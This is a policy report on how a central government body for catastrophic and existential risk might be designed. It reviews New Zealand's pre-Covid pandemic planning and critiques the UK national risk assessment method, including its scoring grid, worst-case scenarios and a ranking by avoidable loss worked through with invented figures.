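# Designing a central government body for catastrophic risk: structural options and the criteria of transparency, adaptiveness and accountability

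## What a central body for catastrophic risk is meant to fix

Governments usually divide the work on large-scale dangers by subject. A health ministry plans for pandemics, a defence ministry plans for nuclear attack, and sometimes nobody plans for a volcanic eruption big enough to dim the sun around the world. The ministry responsible for planning for a risk is that risk's lead department. A central risk body would gather the departments' assessments, compare the risks and rank them. People who want such a body disagree about whether to put it beside the head of government, under Parliament, or somewhere independent of both.

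A global catastrophic risk could kill about a tenth of humanity or more, or do damage on a comparable scale. An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. This report starts from the proposal in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, by the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2021), who use "extreme risk" for both. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, found several competing definitions and no consensus in the field. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, count only deaths, while Boyd and Wilson also count trillions of dollars of damage. Covid-19 killed well under one per cent of the world's population but cost trillions, so it meets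 Boyd and Wilson's definition but not Rhodes and Kemp's.

A national risk register is a government's list of serious national risks, with the likelihood and impact of each. The United Kingdom publishes its register, but New Zealand's was secret when Boyd and Wilson wrote. An officer of Parliament, such as New Zealand's auditor-general, reports to the legislature rather than to ministers. An arm's-length body is a public body that a government sets up but ministers do not run day to day. One example is Pharmac, which decides which medicines New Zealand subsidises.

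### Where the idea came from

The proposal joins two older lines of work. One is the study of human extinction as a subject in its own right. Sundaram and Mani trace it from physicists such as Szilard and Einstein, who worried about the atomic bomb, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper on extinction scenarios treated very different dangers as one class. Grouping asteroids, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence together naturally raises the question of who in government is responsible for all of them.

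Some countries have also set up government foresight offices. New Zealand had a Commission for the Future in the 1980s, Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, Singapore set up a Centre for Strategic Futures in 2010, and Wales has a commissioner who represents people not yet born. Boyd and Wilson reviewed these bodies and found very little about extreme risk. On the Welsh commissioner's website, they found three documents containing the word "catastrophic" and none containing "existential".

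In 2021, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther published *Future Proof*, a plan for how Britain could handle extreme risks. In New Zealand that year, the former chief science adviser Peter Gluckman and Anne Bardsley proposed that the auditor-general oversee national risk assessment, and Boyd and Wilson made a separate proposal. The United States followed in 2022 with a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires officials to assess such risks and account for them in disaster planning. Internationally, Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee these risks or coordinate responses to them.

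### What went wrong in New Zealand before Covid-19

Boyd and Wilson begin with Covid-19. They argue that New Zealand's pandemic plan focused on influenza even though experts had long warned about coronaviruses, and that decision makers "had not contemplated" border closure and managed quarantine, which proved to be the most effective measures.

The influenza criticism is justified, because New Zealand's national plan was still an influenza plan even after the country had added the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS to its list of notifiable diseases, as the Office of the Auditor-General's *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response* (2022) records. This affected details such as quarantine. For a milder virus, the plan suggested that travellers quarantine themselves voluntarily for two days, the period in which planners expected most infected people to show symptoms. Covid-19 symptoms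 often take longer to appear. Epidemiologists, in a paper covered by Research Professional News, criticised the plan more broadly for assuming that nobody could stop the next pandemic and so excluding a strategy of elimination "without explicitly saying so".

The criticism of border planning is wrong as stated. The Ministry of Health's *New Zealand Influenza Pandemic Plan* (2017) includes a phase named "Keep It Out", with options to refuse craft or people from affected areas, close the border to some categories of arrival, formally notify pilots of border closure, and quarantine people in dedicated facilities. It cites modelling in which cutting the number of incoming travellers was the most effective single border measure. Officials had also rehearsed some of these measures in a November 2017 workshop, which took participants through the border and containment measures needed to delay pandemic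 influenza (Ministry of Health, *Exercise Pomare Post Exercise Report*, 2018).

The planners had not prepared for a closure on the scale of 2020. They wrote of keeping the measures up for "weeks or months", but the restrictions ran from 19 March 2020 to 31 July 2022, according to *Impact of the COVID‐19 related border restrictions on influenza*. Their caution had support from the World Health Organization, which before 2020 advised against border closures. However, *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, a 2017 paper, argued that closure could be a rational choice for an island facing a severe enough disease.

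Failure to foresee the risk is only part of the explanation, and probably the smaller part. The Auditor-General's office found that when officials met about the new virus in January 2020, they learned that agencies had not fully implemented the recommendations of the 2017/18 exercise and that the Ministry had not revised the plan to reflect them. No central mechanism in regular use checked whether agencies had up-to-date pandemic plans or whether those plans were consistent with each other. This evidence supports a body that checks plans and follows up on recommendations at least as strongly as it supports one that identifies new risks.

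The government has been slow to fix its pandemic planning. The Ministry of Health replaced the 2017 plan with an interim one in July 2024 but kept the focus on respiratory pathogens. That year, the Royal Commission of Inquiry COVID-19 Lessons Learned recommended that a central agency coordinate pandemic preparedness. In 2025 the ministry was writing a broader framework, but it planned to finish it only after the Commission's second phase, whose report came out on 10 March 2026.

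### From seven problems to seven features

Boyd and Wilson list seven problems with how governments handle extreme risks and turn each into a feature the new body should have. They call this step a deduction, but only some parts of it are close to one.

Anticipation comes first on Boyd and Wilson's list. Governments favour the near term, and discounting, a standard tool of cost-benefit analysis, builds in that preference. At three per cent a year, a loss a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same loss today. Governments also can't learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that allows no second try. Boyd and Wilson therefore want a body that pays independent experts to attack existing plans and that prepares for harmful states, such as blocked sunlight or a failed electricity supply, whatever the cause. They argue well for foresight, but it is an assumption that a new body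 would have more of it than the existing experts. On this point they claim only that such attacks "might have" exposed the weakness of the pandemic plan.

The case for aggregation is the strongest of the seven. Departments use different methods, are busy with daily work, and each believes its own risks are important. A health ministry cannot decide whether the next dollar should go to pandemics or to food supplies for a nuclear winter, because it does not see both risks. It follows almost directly that government needs a central, aggregating function. Whether that function needs a new organisation is less clear, since a finance ministry or a cabinet committee can also see across departments.

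The argument that a central body is needed for coordination has a gap. Boyd and Wilson point out that markets undersupply protection that benefits everyone, and that the world lacks adequate treaties on the problem. These are reasons for governments to act, and to act together, but not for a single government to set up a coordinating body. The Auditor-General's finding about unconnected pandemic plans supports such a body better than anything in the original argument.

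Short election cycles cause politicisation. A new government can drop its predecessor's projects, and officials may avoid writing down bad news that journalists could later request. Boyd and Wilson describe a series of risk reports from the chief science adviser's office that ended when the adviser's term finished and the government changed. They propose an apolitical body, but they also hold that the public's appetite for risk should decide which risks a country accepts, and in a democracy that is a political question. Their argument supports protecting the analysis of risks from politics, but it does not show that anyone should, or could, protect the choice of which risks to accept.

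Transparency lets outsiders find the body's mistakes, which is a sound reason for it. A second argument is that publication works as a commitment, because a government that has announced a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it. New Zealand's record is some evidence that a government can avoid doing either. The public Global Health Security Index gave the country 54 out of 100 for pandemic readiness in 2019, and the Ministry of Health told the Auditor-General's office that it did not recognise the findings.

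The argument for an adaptive body is that technology changes quickly and institutions tend to defend their procedures. An outdated influenza plan illustrates both. But the Office of the Auditor-General found that the same officials changed their arrangements quickly once the emergency began in 2020, so the rigidity may have more to do with quiet periods than with particular institutions. Boyd and Wilson also concede that long projects need some rigidity to survive.

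The last problem is accountability. For many risks that cross departmental lines, no person or organisation is responsible for the whole, and the people with most to lose may not have been born yet. New Zealand provides direct evidence of this problem. The Director of Civil Defence Emergency Management could ask to see a department's plan for keeping its own services running, but not its wider emergency plan, and had not been using even that power. Boyd and Wilson conclude that the body needs a designated leader with a duty to report. They assume that naming one person will concentrate responsibility rather than just let everyone else shift the blame.

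Boyd and Wilson make two larger assumptions in all seven steps. The first is that if the system lacks a quality, one new organisation should supply it, though better rules for the existing departments might do as well. The second is that the seven features are compatible, though it is hard for a body to be both close to the prime minister and far from politics. They had no working example to test either assumption on, because by their own account none of the foreign bodies they surveyed could carry out the functions they had in mind.

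### Six different jobs

"Governing" extreme risk can mean at least six jobs, and New Zealand's arrangements around 2020 show how far apart they can sit.

| Function | What it involves | Who did it in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Estimate how likely a risk is and how much harm it would do | A team in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, using a secret register |
| Rank | Put different risks on one scale and set priorities | No public ranking existed |
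| Advise | Recommend action to ministers or Parliament | For pandemics, the Ministry of Health |
| Coordinate | Make departments' plans and actions fit together | The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet during the response; before it, no mechanism was in use for pandemic plans |
| Oversee | Check that the owners of risks have done what they should | No central mechanism in regular use |
| Command | Give orders with legal force in an emergency | The Prime Minister and medical officers of health |

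Command is the most tightly defined of these. Under the Epidemic Preparedness Act 2006, the Prime Minister may issue an epidemic notice only if the Director-General of Health recommends it. The notice gives medical officers special powers, including the power to quarantine people. It lasts at most three months, though the Prime Minister can renew it. Boyd and Wilson's proposed body would assess and rank risks, advise, coordinate across government and provide oversight, but their long list of functions includes no command powers.

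Many disputes about design are about which of these jobs matters most. An auditor-general is well placed to oversee but badly placed to coordinate, because auditors lose their independence if they help to run what they audit. The reverse is true of a unit beside the prime minister. A government could have both, and Boyd and Wilson say the ideal might be a package of measures, although their first choice is a parliamentary commissioner working with a select committee. They want the same entity to design the national strategy for extreme risks and oversee its implementation, which is a problem because it would be judging the results of its own plan.

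### The case for leaving risks with the departments

Influenza experts work in and around health ministries, and power grid experts work with the energy ministry. A small central team that relies on their figures may add little, but if it builds its own expertise, the country pays for that expertise twice and the central team's version is probably weaker. Boyd and Wilson partly accept this when comparing the options, acknowledging that any new agency would have trouble developing expertise across all the other agencies. The British government defends its lead departments on similar grounds.

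Responsibility could also become less clear. If a ministry and a central body are both responsible for pandemics, each can blame the other after a failure. New Zealand already had this problem. The Auditor-General's office found that the various plans, guides and frameworks were hard to understand together, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet admitted that agencies needed to better understand what a lead agency was.

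Leaving everything to the departments also has weaknesses. A 2017 review rated 15 of 17 areas of management at the Ministry of Health as weak or in need of improvement, so the ministry had the expertise but was struggling to use it. Even a good lead department cannot credibly rank its own risk against another ministry's or independently check its own plans. The duplication objection is therefore strong against a central body that assesses risks from scratch or takes command in a crisis, but much weaker against one that ranks risks and oversees departments.

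New Zealand already had a central group for part of this work, which complicates the reformers' case. The Hazard Risk Board was supposed to govern nationally significant risks, including pandemics, but it had not been meeting regularly before Covid-19 emerged. In 2020 it did not meet until June, the second year in a row with a gap of about six months. At that meeting, members agreed they needed to shift their discussions from individual issues to risks across the whole system. The Auditor-General's office responded by recommending central coordination and clearer roles among existing agencies, and did not ask for a new agency.

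## How separate risk assessments are combined into one ranking

New Zealand had no public ranking of its national risks around 2020, so Britain is a better example of how a government compares very different dangers on one scale. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, runs a classified exercise called the National Security Risk Assessment. Before 2019 it ran two exercises, one on domestic emergencies over five years and one on wider security risks over twenty. According to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2023), made public through the national Covid-19 inquiry, merging them let officials compare attacks with accidents, and foreign risks with domestic ones, for the first time. The government publishes a public version, the National Risk Register, most recently as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026).

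A risk's place in the assessment can affect national security strategy as well as emergency planning, because Britain has based its national security strategies on such an assessment since 2010 (Blagden 2018, *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*).

### A pandemic in the British assessment

The process starts in a department, which for a pandemic is the Department of Health and Social Care. In 2019, a department that wanted to add a risk wrote a rationale with references and took it to a cross-government steering group chaired by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergencies team. Guidance for that round, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, required accidents and natural hazards to have at least about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The guidance gives this in one place as 0.00001 per cent, but the correct figure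 is 0.001 per cent. For an attack, officials needed credible evidence that someone had the intent and the means, and that Britain was vulnerable.

The steering group also asked whether the new scenario had consequences that no other risk covered, and what adding it would mean for contingency planning. The second question seems out of place in an exercise for measuring risk, because the burden of preparing for a risk can then influence whether it is included.

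Next, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the event that officials find plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), a chapter from an edition that officials wrote after Covid-19, describes a pandemic scenario in which half the population falls ill. Of those with symptoms, 4 per cent (1.34 million people) need hospital care and 2.5 per cent (about 840,000) die. Officials assumed that nobody managed to slow the disease.

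The department then scores the scenario. In 2019 it used a spreadsheet of indicators from the Secretariat, such as deaths, evacuations, fuel supply and public outrage, and gave each a score from 0 to 5. The indicators fall under seven headings: human welfare, essential services, the economy, security, behaviour, international order and the environment. In the later edition, the pandemic scored 5 for human welfare, security and international order, and 0 for the environment. Its indicators totalled 103 out of a possible 145 points, and its final impact score was 5. A smaller outbreak of a new disease scored 5 for the economy and for essential services and averaged just over 3 across the seven headings, but its final score was 4, so the final score is neither the highest heading score nor the average.

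Experts review each assessment after the lead department, which is responsible for the risk, has drafted it, or sometimes during drafting. In 2019 ten review groups, from cyber specialists to behavioural scientists, examined the risks that cut across most departments. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, now do this, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The lead department still applies the method, so it produces the first draft of every number.

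Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of attacks over two, because attackers' plans change faster than natural hazards do. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) gives a pandemic an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4. It describes a catastrophic impact only in general terms, as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee and based partly on twelve interviews with civil servants, gives the thresholds used around 2020.

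| Score | Likelihood, 2026 | Impact, 2026 | Deaths, about 2020 | Economic cost, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Up to £10m |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | £10m–£100m |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | £100m–£1bn |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | £1bn–£10bn |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over £10bn |

The scales are roughly logarithmic. Each step up multiplies the likelihood or the deaths by about five, and the cost by ten. The scales also stop at 5, which Hilton argues plays down the largest risks. If the death scale continued in fivefold steps, the 840,000 deaths in the pandemic scenario would score 9. With the cap, they score 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,100 people.

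Officials plot every risk on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against impact. The 2026 register has 95 entries, 87 of them standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Under the 2019 guidance, risks in the red corner probably needed their own plans, and the rest could mostly share generic ones. The grid sorts risks into groups but does not rank them, and the officials who ran the exercise knew this. In the foreword to the 2019 assessment, they asked readers to concentrate on planning rather than "where specific risks fall on the matrix". Deciding where to spend additional money requires another method.

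### Ranking by avoidable loss

Boyd and Wilson would rank risks by "annualised expected avoidable disutility impact". Disutility is harm of any kind, which the examples below measure in pounds. "Expected" means multiplied by its probability, and "avoidable" limits the count to the part of the harm that some action would prevent. They also want cost-effectiveness to guide priorities, which means dividing by what the action costs:

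**Return per pound = (p × L × a) ÷ c**

Here p is the chance of the event in a year, L is the loss if it happens, a is the share of that loss the action would prevent, and c is the action's cost per year. The following figures are invented.

| Risk | Annual chance | Loss | Expected loss a year | Share averted | Averted loss a year | Annual cost | Return per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1 in 20 | £2bn | £100m | 50% | £50m | £10m | 5 |
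| Pandemic | 1 in 50 | £500bn | £10bn | 5% | £500m | £200m | 2.5 |
| Nuclear winter | 1 in 1,000 | £5tn | £5bn | 2% | £100m | £5m | 20 |

The pandemic ranks first by expected loss, followed by nuclear winter and then, far behind, the flood. When the risks are ranked by return per pound, nuclear winter comes first and the pandemic last, because in this example a little planning for blocked sunlight is cheap and pandemic preparation is expensive.

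With the older cost thresholds, the British grid would score the flood 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, the pandemic 4 and 5, and nuclear winter 2 and 5. The pandemic and nuclear winter therefore get the same impact score, even though one costs ten times as much as the other. The grid also leaves out the cost of acting and how much good the action would do.

The return on the nuclear winter plan depends heavily on the annual chance of nuclear winter, which nobody knows. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the return falls from 20 to 2 and the plan drops from first place to last. The ranking by expected loss does not change, since the expected loss from nuclear winter is still £500m a year, five times that from the flood. A central risk body could make this easier by asking for the break-even point instead of the probability. The nuclear winter plan beats the flood scheme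 if the annual chance is above 1 in 4,000, and it pays for itself if the chance is above 1 in 20,000. Experts who would refuse to estimate the chance might still agree on whether it is above or below each of these thresholds.

Ranking by return per pound has its own weakness when projects are large relative to the budget. With £200m to spend, a government that worked down the list would fund the nuclear winter plan and the flood scheme, which would avert £150m of losses a year, but it could then no longer afford the pandemic programme. Spending the whole budget on the pandemic programme would avert £500m. Each figure also describes a single action, and a second flood scheme would probably return less than the first. The formula therefore ranks actions rather than risks, so a body that used it would need departments to submit costed proposals as well as scenarios.

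Britain already has rough values for the first two terms. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) puts the cost of an influenza pandemic at £1.9 trillion, in a scenario adapted from the national register. A 5 to 25 per cent chance of a pandemic over five years is about 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 a year. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of very roughly £19bn to £106bn a year, although the likelihood is for a pandemic of any unknown pathogen and the cost is for influenza. The scoring doesn't cover what share of the loss a given programme would avert or how much the programme would cost.

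### Guessed probabilities

In the invented example, the range of pandemic likelihoods is wide enough to change the ranking. The pandemic programme returns about £1.30 per pound at 1 in 100 and about £7 at 1 in 18, so it could rank well behind the flood scheme or well ahead of it. The problem is worse at the bottom of the scale, where "under 0.2 per cent" over five years covers everything rarer than about 1 in 2,500 a year. Within that column, the return on the nuclear winter plan falls from £8 per pound to £0.20 at the old cut-off of 1 in 100,000. Most of the extreme risks that interest Boyd and Wilson probably belong at that end of the scale.

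Estimates for different kinds of risk also come from different evidence. The 2019 assessors mostly used historical records and models for natural hazards, and intelligence and expert judgement for attacks. They admitted that their method tended to push attacks towards the likely side of the grid, even though they had less confidence in those estimates.

Historical records can mislead because people tend to look only at the recent ones. Hilton points out that Britain added volcanic ash to its risk assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, even though evidence from the 1700s had long suggested such an event was likely.

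Departments may also overstate or understate risks to affect their priority. A 2019 report by Parliament's science office raised this concern, and Hilton heard similar comments in interviews. This evidence about motives is hearsay, and neither source measures how often departments do this. But departments do have an incentive to distort their estimates, and it would grow if funding depended on the ranking. Hilton wants the central team to have the power to challenge departmental estimates.

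### One scenario for a whole risk

A pandemic might kill ten thousand people or ten million. The expected loss from a risk is the sum of the losses in all its possible scenarios, each weighted by its probability: p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ and so on. The British method counts only one scenario for each risk. The 2019 assessors illustrated the problem with animal disease. Their worst case was foot and mouth disease, which might be unlikely in a given period, but the chance of at least one of the many other exotic animal diseases was much higher.

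The omission matters most where losses have a fat tail, meaning that very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore in the average. If disasters ten times as deadly were also ten times as rare, million-death disasters would kill as many people per year, on average, as thousand-death disasters. If they were only five times as rare, each tenfold step in size would account for twice as many expected deaths as the step below it, and the largest of five steps would account for just over half of the total. A reasonable worst case leaves out these largest events. Boyd and Wilson think that national registers quite possibly omit almost all of the risk for this reason. Nobody can confirm "almost all" without knowing the shape of the tail, but the registers clearly understate the risk.

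It is also unclear how officials decide what is reasonable. Hilton found that the influenza scenario was based on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". If so, the scenario included a judgement about the health service's capacity, but officials entered it in the grid as if it were a measurement of influenza. Hilton also found that the financial crisis in the 2020 register was about ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates.

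Covid-19 exposed the problem, because the 2019 assessors had split new human diseases into two entries. They gave an influenza-type pandemic an impact of 5. They gave an emerging infectious disease, which explicitly included a respiratory coronavirus, an impact of 3, with a note that confidence was low. They modelled this second entry on the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea and on SARS in 2003. According to Hilton, the public register of the time put deaths from an emerging disease at up to 100. Covid-19 killed about 51,000 people in Britain in its first six months, by UKHSA's count. Civil servants told Hilton that the earlier estimates were justifiable on the evidence available. Hilton disagrees, citing academic papers from 2017 that warned of non-influenza pandemics killing millions. Hilton's argument is stronger, since an entry with low confidence and a precedent like SARS should have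 had a far larger upper bound.

Officials have since rewritten the pandemic entry so that it no longer depends on one disease, but the edition after Covid-19 still contained an inconsistency. The pandemic scenario assumes that every countermeasure fails. The emerging disease scenario next to it assumes that contact tracing and isolation work, limiting the outbreak to at most 2,000 cases, a quarter of them fatal. Comparing their scores therefore sets a risk before the government acts against a risk after it has acted successfully. Hilton suggests scoring each risk both ways. This would also provide part of the input for the avoidable-loss formula, because the difference between a risk's two scores estimates the loss that existing measures prevent.

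### Linked risks and shared consequences

The 2019 guidance distinguishes linked risks, where one event causes another or both share a cause (such as storms bringing floods), from compound risks, where one event worsens another without causing it (such as heavy snow during a fuel shortage). Departments had to list both kinds, but the assessment scored only single events. UKHSA still assesses health risks mostly in isolation, with one exception for a winter in which several seasonal illnesses arrive together.

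Scoring risks separately can badly understate the chance of two disasters happening in the same year. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 50 chance per year will coincide about once in 2,500 years. If the first has a 50% chance of causing the second, they will coincide at least once in 100 years. The public inquiry found that neglecting how one disaster can cause another was one of the main flaws in Britain's preparations for Covid-19, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospital trusts.

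Because risks are linked, an action can also be worth more than its own line in the table shows. A food reserve helps as much in a volcanic winter as in a nuclear one. Suppose a volcanic winter has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a £5 trillion loss, of which the £5m plan from the example would avert 2 per cent. That adds 10 to the plan's return, so even with nuclear winter at 1 in 10,000, the plan returns 12 and goes back to first place. The ranking should therefore count an action's benefits across every risk it affects. A single department will rarely see all of those risks, which is probably the best technical argument for ranking centrally.

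### Short horizons and losses without a price

When the Cabinet Office merged its two assessments in 2019, it also shortened the horizon to two years. It has since changed this to two to five years. A short horizon suits people deciding what to stockpile this winter, but it understates two kinds of risk. A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year amounts to about half a per cent over five years and nearly 10 per cent over a century. Other risks are small now but growing, and their current probability is a poor guide to the value of acting early. The government assesses slow-moving problems such as climate change in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, with a different method, so they do not appear on the same grid as floods and pandemics. Canada links the short-term and long-term views more closely. In Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants vote on the order of magnitude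 of each impact over the next five years, and a separate component covers how the risk is expected to change over thirty.

The human welfare indicators in the 2019 guidance also reduce the measured loss, because they count only deaths in the United Kingdom and British nationals harmed abroad. This is a natural choice for a national government, but by definition most victims of a global catastrophe would live elsewhere.

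Extinction is the hardest case for the formula. A programme that costs £10m a year and removes a one-in-a-billion annual chance of human extinction breaks even only if avoiding extinction is worth £10 quadrillion. If the government counts only the 67 million people in Britain, each life would have to be worth about £150m, and the programme looks absurd. If it counts everyone alive, the figure falls to about £1.25m. If it also counts future generations, the required value per person may fall to pennies, so almost any programme would pass, including those based on tiny, made-up probabilities.

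Boyd and Wilson's "disutility" avoids valuing humanity in pounds, but somebody still has to decide how many floods would be as bad as human extinction. They would ask the public about values through surveys and citizens' juries, and they want stakeholders to agree on an "acceptable risk". One way to use such an agreement would be to set a ceiling on the annual chance of any unrecoverable loss, then look for the cheapest way to stay below it. This would avoid ranking extinction against floods. The ceiling would be a political choice and could easily be arbitrary, but voters could at least see it.

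### The political criticism of risk registers

Some critics think that better arithmetic would not fix the main problems with national risk assessments. Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty compared the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments in *National risk registers* (2012). According to *National Risk Assessments*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, they warned that governments presented these assessments as objective and so glossed over the politics in them. Boyd and Wilson summarise more of the critics' argument. Registers can seem more precise than they are, usually rely on historical data, and largely ignore the social causes of man-made risks. People with vested interests can interpret the uncertainty in their own favour. And because probabilities depend on what governments do, a list of problems may lead officials to treat those probabilities as fixed when they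 could change them. Lidén (2022), in *A better foundation for national security*, describes the hope of securing a society through such assessments as a modernist dream that resembles a nightmare of undemocratic state control.

The British evidence supports much of this criticism. The indicators cover only effects within the UK, and departments have reasons to skew their scores. The objection that the scores are falsely precise is weaker, because the bands are wide and assessors record their confidence in each estimate, although the grid can still make a guess look more precise than it is.

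Ranking risks by avoidable loss answers one of the objections, because it starts from what governments can do. It could make value judgements either harder or easier to see. A return of 20 looks more scientific than a red square on a risk matrix, and it can conceal a decision about whose deaths count. But if officials publish the formula, they have to state that decision as a number, and opponents can change the number to see how the ranking changes.

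### Planning by consequence and other remedies

Preparing for harmful states whatever their cause, as Boyd and Wilson suggest, avoids much of the ranking problem. British officials have done a version of this for years, taking the worst level of each common consequence across all scenarios as a planning assumption. In 2019 the assumption for drawn-out mass casualties was 32.8 million people ill or injured and 820,000 dead.

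Those figures came entirely from the influenza scenario. The next worst causes on the same sheet were cold weather, with up to 3,000 deaths, and heatwaves, with up to 2,000. So planning by consequence still depends on scenarios, because the largest one sets the target and tends to shape the plan. According to NHS Providers' summary, the inquiry found that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects and neglected stopping its spread. A list of consequences encourages this mistake, since prevention acts on causes. The approach works better for blocked sunlight or a failed power grid, where Britain could do little about many of the causes.

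The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on single worst cases. That would bring the method closer to the sum over many versions of a risk, although three or four scenarios can still leave out the tail. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method to consider multiple scenarios and plans to apply the results from 2027. Hilton makes two suggestions that would take less work: scoring the quality of the evidence behind each probability, and sending the whole assessment to an academic institute for a second opinion, as Switzerland does.

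Another option is to assess the country's ability to cope instead of the risks themselves. Canada's method includes assessing the capabilities needed to prevent hazards or reduce their impact. The British government tests 23 response capabilities against the planning assumptions, and in 2026 it set up a dedicated team to challenge its assessment of them. Weak capabilities are easier to observe than the probability of a nuclear winter. But the results still depend on how demanding the planning assumptions are, and these come from the reasonable worst cases.

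## A unit or ministry inside the executive

A team that ranks risks has to get figures from the health, defence and energy ministries and then tell some of them that their risk belongs lower on the list. Ministries have little reason to cooperate unless somebody powerful backs the team. Governments therefore usually put the team in the department that serves the head of government, such as the Cabinet Office in Britain or the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) in New Zealand.

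A unit close to the head of government has practical advantages. It can read intelligence about a hostile state's weapons, which an outside commission might see late or not at all. It can comment on a ministry's spending plans before ministers settle the budget. Other departments also tend to answer its questions quickly, because they assume the prime minister wants to know.

The unit's power depends on the prime minister's support, however. A prime minister who loses interest can give it a different task, keep its reports private, move its staff to more urgent work or close it, usually without asking the legislature. Closing it also carries little immediate political risk, since voters rarely notice that nobody is planning for a disaster that hasn't happened. This kind of unit is therefore strongest under leaders who care about extreme risks, although they probably need it less than other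 leaders do.

### How Britain shares the work

British ministers discuss preparation for emergencies in the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee the Prime Minister set up in July 2024. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, chairs it. The officials who run the system work in the COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where the government manages crises.

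An update by the UK Government (2025) on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry describes how this works for "whole-system" risks, such as pandemics and national power cuts. This category is broader than global catastrophic risk because it includes events such as a power cut confined to Britain. The Cabinet Office now co-leads on each of these risks with the lead department. For several of them, the two jointly chair a board that reviews the plans of individual sectors and can refer problems to the ministers' committee. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each risk, with rough thresholds for when it would take over the response.

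In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the electricity system operator to restore supply. The health and education departments would deal with hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the departments and get decisions from ministers. Its officials have also compared existing plans with the knock-on effects of each disaster to find and fill gaps.

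In 2022 the Cabinet Office split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into two teams, one for long-term resilience and one for immediate crises. About three years later, in 2025, it merged them back into a single unit, the COBR Directorate. The official reason for the merger was to put more weight on practical delivery, and people who have managed a real emergency probably write better plans.

Urgent work could push out less urgent planning. In the year to mid-2026 the directorate supported responses to heatwaves, three storms, terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak, a war in the Middle East and the evacuation of British passengers from a ship with hantavirus on board. All of these needed people immediately, but none was close to a global catastrophe. A directorate this busy could easily postpone a plan for a volcanic winter. No published evidence shows that this has happened, but the merger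 removed a safeguard against it.

### The dispute over lead departments

The Covid-19 inquiry went further, recommending that the government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies and make the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for them. Departments would still lead on smaller risks. In a March 2025 letter to the government, the inquiry argued that other departments had limited ability to oversee and coordinate the whole of government (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). A health department can plan for hospitals, but it cannot make the Treasury design a wage subsidy or the education department prepare for school closures.

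The government agreed that the centre needed "a stronger and more directive role" but kept the lead departments. It argued that these departments have the expertise, the tools and the working relationships with their sectors, and that duplicating these in the Cabinet Office would leave hospitals or power companies unsure whom to deal with.

These arguments are mostly about different jobs. The inquiry's is about the authority to coordinate departments and make them act, while the government's is about the knowledge to assess a risk and write the technical parts of a plan. Someone could accept both and conclude that the Cabinet Office should be in charge of the overall plan while the health department writes most of it. Co-leadership could become something fairly close to this.

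The inquiry also overstated its case when it wrote that the evidence "demonstrated overwhelmingly" that a department at the heart of government must lead. The evidence shows that the existing model failed in 2020, but not that the Cabinet Office would have done better. The Cabinet Office had chaired the steering group for the 2019 risk assessment, which badly underestimated the risk from a new coronavirus.

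Co-leadership also makes it less clear who is responsible. For the worst risks there are now two lines of accountability, although the Cabinet Office still describes the lead-department model as providing a clear line. The thresholds in the internal plans determine who takes charge once a disaster begins, but not who is at fault if the plan was poor. In June 2025 the government promised to publish, by the end of that year, a statement of what it expects from lead departments, including their duties at each stage from identifying a risk to recovering from it.

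In its letter, the inquiry complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" and said it was unclear what the Cabinet Office's greater role would involve. The government addressed some of these complaints the following month in the Amber Book, its manual for managing crises, which sets out the Cabinet Office's role in whole-system emergencies. But the Amber Book is doctrine rather than law, and the plans for individual risks are internal, so outsiders can't judge whether the thresholds are sensible. The inquiry also asked for an independent statutory body to check preparations.

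### New Zealand gives the job to its health ministry

New Zealand's central risk team keeps the national risk register, which was once secret. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet now publishes a list of 28 national risks and names a "strategic coordination agency" to lead the government's overall approach to each. The Ministry of Health, for instance, leads on communicable disease, and the Treasury leads on the failure of a major bank. Boards of departmental chief executives oversee groups of risks.

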